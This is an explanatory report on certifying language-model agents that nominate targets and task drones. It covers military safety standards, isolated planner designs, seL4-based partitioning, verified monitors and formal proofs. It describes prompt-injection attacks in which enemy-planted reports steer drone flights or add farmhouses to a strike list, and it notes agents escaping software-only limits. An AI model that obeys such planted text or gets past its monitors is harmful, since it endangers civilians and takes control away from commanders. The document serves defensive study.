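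The senior review applies to weapons that can select and engage targets with no further human action. The bridge agent only nominates targets, so it is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes software that suggests targets to a person. The testing rules might then apply, but the three officials would not review the agent, even if planted text could make it fill the strike list with farmhouses. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

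The rule may already be out of date. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have been published by the start of December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June, concerned that a rapid rewrite could compress testing and verification. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

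### The standards behind the reviews

Two standards shape much of the engineering work. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, requires engineers to identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and analyse software more thoroughly when it has more control over a serious hazard. DO-178C, a civil aviation standard from 2011 that military programmes often adopt, requires developers to trace every software requirement to its code and tests, and to trace the code and tests back to the requirements. It sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would have minor effects and 71 for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

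The Pentagon's current system safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, as amended in September 2023 (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists the hazards of autonomy and artificial intelligence among those that engineers must assess. In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard. A revision F would follow if officials approve one.

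NATO's counterpart for munitions software is the guide AOP-52, whose 2008 edition appears in 2012 slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association. Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Under the American standard, according to the NDIA slides, engineers judge how much control the software has over a hazard and combine that with the severity of the harm to get an index. The index determines how much analysis they must do, with 1 the most demanding. Suppose a wrong nomination could kill someone. If the agent only gives information to staff who decide, the index is 3, so engineers analyse the requirements and the architecture and run safety tests. If the agent could order the strike with nobody able to step in, the index is 1, and they must also analyse the detailed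 design and the code.

Nobody can trace a language model's behaviour to lines of code with a stated purpose, because it comes from billions of numbers. An isolation architecture offers a way round this by passing the model's calls through a monitor short enough to analyse, which permits or blocks them. A strict certifier could still object that the model chooses among the permitted calls, and that one of them may kill someone.

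### Changes that nobody declares

Certifiers normally review a system again when somebody changes it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons that forbids the services to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and officials to reuse one another's approvals. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so details may differ from those given here.

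That rule makes sense for a radio jammer, which will work the same way next month. It would suit an agent with memory badly, because the agent's behavior can change after a week of reading reports even if nobody has changed the software.

Monitoring in service would catch some of this. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

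### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence current testing can justify in an agent for command and control. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they inferred eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken. The first two columns below summarise their analysis, and the third applies it to the designs for the bridge.

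| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it | What isolation restores |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | It builds new sequences of actions | A count of permitted calls, though not of their effects in combination |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses what to read as it works | Declared forms limit what reaches the planner |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents join after approval | The monitor refuses any tool not on the list |
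| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow | The monitor repeats its answers, but the model does not |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory builds up in service | Evidence about the monitor lasts, but evidence about the model does not |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities | A fixed plan holds, where the task allows one |
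| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents pass free text to one another | Declared forms give testers an interface to test |
| A person can supervise the system | It works faster than a person can follow | Very little |

One of their hypothetical cases shows how the first assumption fails. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack starts. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes treats both as unit reassignments and samples one of them. If the sample is the maintenance unit, the test passes without checking the proposal that would leave the attack exposed.

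An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the two. According to Richard and colleagues, the damage is to the argument. A programme can collect all the evidence its process requires and still have no good reason to think that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one.

They acknowledge that they reviewed only public documents, so a classified programme may have solved some of these problems. They also acknowledge that they inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and methods, without testing an agent. The inference looks sound for the assumptions about inputs and memory, where the mechanism is clear, but how much each weakness matters in practice is less certain.

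### Ten narrower claims

For seven of the assumptions, Richard and colleagues identified a total of ten claims that a tester would have to establish for the argument to hold again.

| Claim | Evidence testers could gather | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Tests across a declared range of conditions, as for self-driving cars | Weather and roads are easier to list than an enemy's moves |
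| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | Labelling is slow, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Software checks dangerous actions against formal rules before they happen | Constraints enforced on each tool call | The rules cover limits, not the mission's goal |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many repeats of the same task, then monitoring | Average scores can hide instability |
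| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it is justified | Logs, replays and swapped memory items | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| A correction reaches every copy of wrong information in time | Rollback, and comparison with a frozen twin | Harm builds up before the last copy changes |
| Evidence about the parts holds for the assembled system | Tests and attacks on the whole assembly | They cover only the scenarios tried |
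| Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages | The methods are new |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spreads | Known faults planted between agents | Checks miss content that is well formed but wrong |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals | Monitoring in integration tests and in service | Nobody has validated the thresholds |

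Richard and colleagues gather some discouraging findings. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. For any design with a planner and a reader, certifying the two models separately would therefore not cover the pair. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised an AI judge's false positives by up to 90%. They conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploration than to certification.

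They find that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. If the methods mature, a certifier could accept narrower claims: that an agent is fit for one role under stated conditions, that testers can judge the steps it took as well as its answer, that software enforces certain limits, and that its variation between runs stays within a measured range. They do not address whether a person can supervise an agent, which they call the largest gap. The Pentagon has promised human oversight of its agents, but so far that promise depends on someone being present, without evidence that the person can intervene effectively.

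### Executable constraints

The claim about enforced limits is the one that isolation architectures address most directly. Richard and colleagues describe several ways to support it.

A constraint language like Progent's lets testers write precise rules, such as which kinds of action need prior authorisation, and a checker enforces them on each tool call. Tests of such checkers have begun to include add-ons that vendors have already released, but they still cover a narrow range of conditions.

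A behavioural contract sets conditions that must hold before and after an action. Because a random system will sometimes break them, the agent satisfies the contract if its probability of complying is at least a stated value. This guarantee weakens over many missions. An agent that complies in 99% of missions has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation, if the missions are independent. The estimate also depends on conditions in service resembling those in the test, which an enemy will try to prevent.

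In a two-stage design, engineers do the demanding work once, before fielding, by proving that the policy has a certain property, for example that it never permits a nomination within 500 metres of a listed hospital. In service, the software only checks each call against the policy.

All of these are limited because a mission goal in ordinary language is much vaguer than a property that software can prove. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the boundaries of the mission. Software can prove that an agent never nominates a target outside the brigade's area, but not that it finds the launcher that matters most, so a certifier would have to judge its performance on that goal by other means.

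### Proving separation on a helicopter

A proof about the policy is worth little if an intruder can bypass the software that enforces it. The best precedent for ruling this out on a military vehicle comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme. Security Affairs' *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow* quotes its manager, Kathleen Fisher, as wanting software with machine-checkable proofs that fitted together, so that engineers could build a secure system from secure parts.

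The programme used seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate with each other. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that, in a correct configuration, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. The proofs assume that the processor works as described, and they do not rule out leaks through timing.

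HACMS put the seL4 kernel on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to *SMACCM*, the project log of the Australian team Trustworthy Systems, the Little Bird flew in July 2015 with seL4 running on its mission computer. The next month, the team showed a quadcopter with an seL4 board that handled communication and encryption. The same board ran an ordinary copy of Linux in its own partition, which the team treated as untrusted and gave to the red team, the programme's hired attackers, as a starting point for attacks.

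The red team on the Little Bird started with full administrator rights inside a Linux partition, which is more access than most real intruders would have. It could crash that partition but could not break out or disturb the flight. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), an seL4 developer, reported that they failed completely. His account is not independent, and attackers have little time at a conference.

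At the bridge, the agent would take the place of Linux. Engineers would assume the enemy fully controls the agent, put the monitor in a separate partition, and configure the kernel so that the agent can reach the drone link only through the monitor. The language model could run on a different computer, since only the monitor needs the verified kernel. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes a platform for small unmanned aircraft that runs several such partitions on seL4. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes adding monitors and seL4 to older drones to protect the link to their ground station.

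The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike the Linux partition, is supposed to direct vehicles. Any effect the partition had on the helicopter's flight would have counted as a failure, but an enemy who controls the agent can send drones any order the monitor accepts without breaking out of isolation.

### An assurance case for the isolated agent

With these pieces, a brigade could put the following case to a certifier.

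1. Untrusted input cannot change the agent's control flow.
2. The monitor checks every consequential action.
3. The labels on the data are correct.
4. The policy says what commanders mean.
5. The monitor's code does what the policy says.

Therefore, text that an enemy plants cannot determine the agent's actions or make it exceed its commanders' authority. The five premises do not ensure that the launcher is where the report places it, so they can all hold while a drone flies to an empty field.

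Premise 1 has strong support in theory. If the planner never reads untrusted input, that input cannot alter the plan, and Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for their small programming language. The evidence from working systems is mixed, since CaMeL held up in its developers' tests but not in the PACE team's. The premise also weakens whenever a plan branches on a report, and it fails if the officer pastes enemy text into the request.

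Premise 2 depends mostly on the wiring. If the only cable to the drone network runs from the monitor's computer, an inspector can confirm the premise by looking at the wiring. If the agent and the monitor share a machine, seL4 offers nearly as good a guarantee. Without either the dedicated cable or seL4, the evidence is poor, because Progent can miss built-in tools, and agents escaped software-only limits in 2026.

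Premise 3 is the weakest. No proof can establish it, because a label is a statement about who outside the computer could have written something. Published tests have mostly avoided testing it.

The evidence for premise 4 varies from line to line. A solver can prove that a rule about hospitals holds for every permitted call, and a lawyer can read that rule. Only people can judge whether 500 metres is the right distance and whether the commander would have wanted an exception. The speeding-ticket experiment suggests that programmers easily misjudge such things. Test cases written by lawyers would help, but no armed force seems to have published a set for an agent.

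Premise 5 could have the strongest evidence of any premise, since a monitor can be far smaller than seL4. But no published monitor for language-model agents seems to have a proof of its code comparable to seL4's. The Pentagon's software rules that took effect in September 2026 would also matter here, because they treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

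The premises also differ in how much damage their failure would do. If only premise 1 fails, the monitor still limits the enemy to permitted calls, which at the bridge means flights inside a 10 km square. If premise 2 or 5 fails, nothing limits the agent. A wrong label or a badly written rule does an intermediate amount of damage, because it allows only the calls that depend on it.

A rough calculation suggests that more evidence would help most on the labels. Suppose a certifier is 80% confident in the labels and 99% confident in each of the other four premises. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all five is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 77%. Proving the monitor's code might raise confidence in premise 5 to 99.9%, but that would raise the total only to 78%. Raising confidence in the labels to 90% would raise it to 86%. These numbers are degrees of belief, not failure rates. The enemy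 will also look for the weakest premise, which is another reason to work on the labels first.

Richard and colleagues recommend giving each question that testing cannot settle a named owner and an expiry condition, so that the decision to field a system can be revisited. For the bridge agent, an engineer could own the monitor, and the evidence for it would remain valid until someone changed the code or the processor. The commander would own the policy, which already expires every evening at 18:00. A signals officer would own the labels, and the evidence for them would lapse when anyone connected a new feed.

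## Certifying an agent that writes a new program for each request

Certifiers normally test the same software that will later run. They cannot do this for a code-then-execute design such as CaMeL, because after certification the privileged model writes a new program for each request, such as sending a drone to a bridge, and an interpreter runs it once.

### Two programs for one request

Suppose the officer makes the usual request at 09:00 and repeats it word for word at 11:00. At 09:00 the model writes a program that asks one question about all the reports together:

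```
reports = search_reports("bridge")
cell = ask_quarantined_model("Where is the launcher?", reports, GridCell)
task_sensor(2, cell)
```

At 11:00 it writes a program that goes through the reports one at a time:

```
for report in search_reports("bridge"):
    sighting = ask_quarantined_model("Any launcher here?", report, Sighting)
    if sighting.found:
        task_sensor(2, sighting.cell)
```

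Both programs are reasonable readings of the request. The 09:00 program orders one flight, while the 11:00 program orders one for every sighting, so four reports can produce four flights. Drone 2 then ends up wherever the last report places the launcher, so an enemy who sends that report chooses where the drone finishes. If the policy accepts untrusted locations inside the 10 km square and sets no limit on flights, the reference monitor allows every flight.

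Under DO-178C, a developer would have to trace each line of both programs to a requirement and test it, but the agent has to run them within seconds. Writing a new program for each request also undermines the isolated agent's assurance case, which assumes that untrusted input cannot change the control flow. Whether that is true depends on the program the model writes. It is true of the 09:00 program, but in the 11:00 program the reports determine how often the drone flies.

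A generated program can even let the data it reads choose which tools to call. Garby and colleagues describe a banking task in which the user told CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks turned off, the planner wrote a program with a case for each tool, which could carry out whatever instruction the file contained. Two attacks then succeeded through the file, although the planner had never read it.

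### Whether the Pentagon's software rules apply

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. AI-written code, including scripts, must go through the same or similar review and testing as code written by hand. Developers remain accountable for it. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) takes this as a hint that personnel could face consequences if things go badly.

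The instruction has no clause about code that a system writes and runs while it is in service, but some of its wording would cover such code. It applies to all software throughout its life, except early research and prototypes, and defines software as programs whose instructions cause a computer to perform an operation. Both bridge programs fit that definition. The instruction also requires evidence of how developers built all software on the department's networks, and neither program would have that evidence.

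Other wording is hard to apply to the bridge programs. Reviewers must examine code before anyone integrates it into a codebase, but these programs never enter one. The approval rule covers changes to critical functions, and a program that runs once arguably changes nothing. Developers are accountable, but no developer sees the program.

The instruction can therefore be read two ways. On a strict reading, a person has to approve every program that can move a drone. On a looser reading, the software is the interpreter, and each program is only an input to it, like a query sent to a database. The looser reading is probably closer to what the drafters intended, since the relevant paragraph deals with AI as a tool for developers. But it would allow a programme to avoid human review of safety-critical code by deleting the code after each use. The department could settle this with one sentence,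 and until then a programme can request an exception.

On either reading, the agent itself is an AI-enabled capability. Its developers must set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in service. The instruction also requires a record of which models and versions produced a piece of software. An agent could easily store that record with each program and the request that prompted it, which would let investigators reconstruct a bad flight.

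### Four ways to certify the agent

#### A person reads each program

Someone reading the 11:00 program might notice the loop and ask for a single flight. If that person is the officer who made the request, their review is the only check by someone who knows what the request meant.

Reading each program is also slow. If it takes two minutes, the launcher can move 1 km before the drone leaves. A brigade that makes 60 requests an hour would need two people doing nothing but reading. Few officers can read code, so software would have to turn each program into a plain list of the calls it could make, and an error in that software could leave a flight off the list.

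#### The planner fills in certified templates

Engineers can instead write the programs before fielding and leave blanks in them. The planner picks a template and fills in the blanks, as with a parameterized query. For the bridge it might write:

```
find_and_watch(thing="launcher", place="bridge", drone=2)
```

Ordinary certification works because the code exists in advance. Unlike an action on a fixed menu, a template can include steps that read reports, so the drone can fly to a location the agent has just found. Engineers decide once how to handle conflicting reports, and that choice applies each time. Soldiers already use templates for urgent requests, such as the nine-line radio message for medical evacuation.

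Templates cover only the requests that someone foresaw. Letting the planner chain templates together would cover more requests, but it brings back part of the problem of certifying new programs. Twenty templates make 400 ordered pairs, and testing each template separately would not reveal that one of them moves a drone that another depends on. The planner can also pick the wrong template.

#### A checker examines each program before it runs

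Compiler engineers faced a similar problem, because it is very hard to prove that a large compiler always translates source code into machine code correctly. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate checker tries to prove that each output matches its source. The compiler may then contain errors, as long as the checker is correct. In 2013, researchers used this method to show that the machine code an ordinary compiler had produced for the seL4 kernel matched the C code they had already verified.

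In an agent, the planner takes the place of the compiler. ACE is a partial solution because its software traces every value through a plan before anything runs. Garby and colleagues compare their work with two newer systems, TypeGuard and tacit, in which the model writes programs in languages with strict type systems. The type checker rejects a program that would, for example, send classified data over a network without permission. TypeGuard blocked all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's team-messaging suite, but turning on its policies cut the tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. Across all four suites and two models, tacit blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks. The two systems were tested under different conditions, and neither has a machine-checked proof covering the whole agent.

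A check before the run can reject a program that a monitor checking one call at a time would stop only partway through. Suppose the policy allows three flights. The monitor would let the 11:00 program order three and refuse the fourth, leaving the drone wherever the third report sent it. A checker could detect that the loop might order four flights and reject the program before the drone moved. But a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no checker can decide, for every possible program, whether it will obey such a rule. Designers have to restrict the language, for example by limiting loops to a fixed number of repetitions, or accept that the checker will reject some programs that would have obeyed the rule.

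A checker can prove that an agent's program obeys the policy, but not that it does what the officer asked, because the request is only an English sentence. A compiler's checker avoids this problem because it compares the output with a source program that has an exact meaning.

#### Certifying only the interpreter and the policy

Aircraft engineers use a method called run-time assurance for controllers they cannot verify. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple certified monitor watches a few limits. If the aircraft is about to cross one, the monitor hands control to a simple certified backup. An industry standard for using the method on unmanned aircraft dates from 2017. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a related system that can be certified without predicting what the pilot will do. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls up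 and returns control to the pilot.

In the agent, the generated program acts as the controller, and the interpreter and policy act as the monitor. The evidence then covers every program the planner could write, and nobody has to examine any of them, so certification adds almost no delay. The agent's usefulness depends on how often the policy refuses a call.

Garby and colleagues tested this with Randori, an agent written in their own programming language, on AgentDojo's banking suite. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 18 with its policy checks and 32 without them. The suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide. Part of Randori's advantage comes from letting the planner endorse untrusted data when it writes the program. In a test with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 runs with this ability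 and 30 without it.

Run-time assurance also needs a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft can climb and a drone can circle, but stopping a program halfway may leave things worse than before it ran. Suppose a program moves drone 2 away from a ford, and the monitor then refuses a later call. The ford is now unwatched, and running the program again could repeat the flight. Randori reduces this risk by rehearsing each program against simulated tools until the model accepts it, and only then running it for real.

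#### Comparing the four

| What gets certified | Assurance | Delay for each request | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program, by a person | As good as the reader's attention, but the only check against the officer's intent | Minutes | Any request, while readers keep up |
| A set of templates | Tests and signatures from before fielding | Seconds | Requests that somebody foresaw |
| Each program, by a checker | Proof that this program obeys the policy | Seconds | Programs the checker can follow |
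| The interpreter and policy | Proof that covers every program | Almost none | Any request, until the policy refuses a call |

A brigade can combine these methods according to how much harm an action could do. The certified interpreter should run every program, because the other checks depend on the program executing as written. For drone flights, an automatic check before the program runs is probably enough. Nominations are few and predictable in form, so they suit a template, with an officer approving each one.

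### What researchers have proved

The strongest results for agents come from proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. They catch errors in the proof's reasoning but not in its assumptions.

#### Every program in one language

Garby and colleagues proved their noninterference theorem in the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem covers programs that the model writes during a run. A generated program inherits the label of the conversation that produced it. The proof assumes nothing about what the model writes, so even a model fully controlled by the enemy cannot write a program that bypasses the labels.

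As before, the theorem assumes fixed answer probabilities and data sources inside the program, and it does not cover runs that do not finish. Someone must also label every source correctly and put a policy check on every consequential tool. Any endorsement in the program weakens the protection against untrusted data.

Another of their theorems is that the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability given by the language's mathematical definition. This assumes that the model always returns an answer and draws each one independently. The theorem is probably the closest thing an agent has to seL4's proof, but it covers a research prototype and excludes the code that contacts the model over the network.

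#### Every plan behind a fence

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a theorem that covers all fixed plans. The theorem compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if the enemy cannot use it to tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

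The central theorem covers a monitor that permanently revokes every tool planted text could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted input. Dongol calls this a fence. With this fence, every plan is relatively secure against an enemy who sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that the moment when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies, and that the run ends. It also requires seven conditions to hold in the deployed system.

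| Condition | What could break it at the brigade |
|---|---|
| An ordinary program runs the plan, and the model cannot alter it | A fault in the interpreter |
| The model reaches tools only through the monitor | A built-in tool that the monitor does not cover |
| The model sees untrusted text only after the monitor allows the read | Software that loads attachments automatically |
| The enemy cannot see refusals | An error message to an allied officer whose account the enemy has taken over |
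| The enemy cannot see the monitor's state, the agent's internal steps or when they happen | A watcher who times the drone's flights |
| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory |
| The enemy cannot write to trusted inputs | A patrol report that repeats a farmer's claim |

Even if all seven hold, a fence that includes task_sensor would stop the officer's own flight, because the agent reads the residents' messages before it knows where to send the drone. This is not a failure under the definition, because the reference agent loses the tool as well. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call is also relatively secure. Leaving task_sensor outside the fence allows the flight, but then the theorem no longer applies if planted text could make the agent call that tool.

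The framework covers only leaks. A planted message could add a farmhouse to the strike list without revealing anything to the enemy, and Dongol places such attacks outside the framework's scope. The framework also does not check whether the planner wrote the right plan.

The definition accepts some leaks that a commander would not. Suppose the agent should only answer yes or no when a partner asks whether a patrol is in a given cell, but a planted message makes it send the patrol's exact position. This counts as relatively secure because, for any two positions, the answer to some permitted question could already distinguish them. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

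The framework also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle. In one example, the user approves the use of a tool but not the exact call. Planted text can make the agent use up that approval by sending a secret, and the monitor then blocks the message the user wanted. Approving the exact call prevents this leak to an enemy who only reads the messages, but an enemy who also times them can still learn something. This supports tying a commander's approval to one location, as the nomination policy does.

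#### Probabilities across a chain of calls

The monitor by Solko-Breslin and colleagues compares the combined risk of a chain of calls with one threshold. It needs a failure rate for each detector it uses, such as software that looks for secret positions in outgoing text. Engineers test each detector on examples with known answers and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. If a detector makes no mistakes in 300 tests, its failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

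The time needed to calculate the risk exactly grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the monitor uses a faster method that has been proven never to underestimate the risk. The monitor may refuse a safe action, but it will not allow an action whose true risk is above the threshold. The proof assumes that the failure rates and the description of what each tool does are accurate, that the enemy cannot bypass the monitor, and that the enemy cannot influence detector failures, as noted for decoys and camouflage.

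Whether the monitor allows a program also depends on how the planner writes it. Suppose the threshold is 5% and one missed secret would break the policy. A program that checks a single combined summary carries a risk of at most 1%. A program that checks 40 reports separately could carry up to 40%, because the method adds the risks of the individual checks rather than assuming that their failures are independent. The monitor would allow the first program and refuse the second, though both answer the same request.

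### A correct proof about the wrong program

Suppose the officer makes the request again and the planner decides to use only the newest patrol report:

```
reports = search_reports("bridge", source="patrols")
latest = reports[0]
cell = ask_quarantined_model("Where is the launcher?", latest, GridCell)
task_sensor(2, cell)
```

The search tool lists reports from oldest to newest, so a program that uses `reports[0]` to locate the launcher gets yesterday's report and sends the drone to a place the launcher left twelve hours ago. This failure involves no enemy, and every proved property still holds.

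| Property | Why the program satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data has no influence on the flight | It reads only patrol reports |
| Planted text causes no extra leak | It reads no planted text, and the plan itself orders the flight |
| The risk of breaking the policy is below the threshold | It uses no unreliable detector |
| Every call obeys the policy | It sends drone 2 once, inside the permitted square |

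Most of the certification methods would miss the mistake. An automatic checker accepts the program because it breaks no rule, and a certified interpreter runs it as written. An officer reading the program would see the word "latest" and probably approve. Rehearsal would help only if the simulated reports had different times and the model identified which report it had picked. Templates have the best chance of catching the mistake, because engineers would have tested the code in advance on reports whose order they knew.

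The brigade could add a rule that rejects any location more than 30 minutes old. That would stop this program but not one that searches for the wrong bridge.
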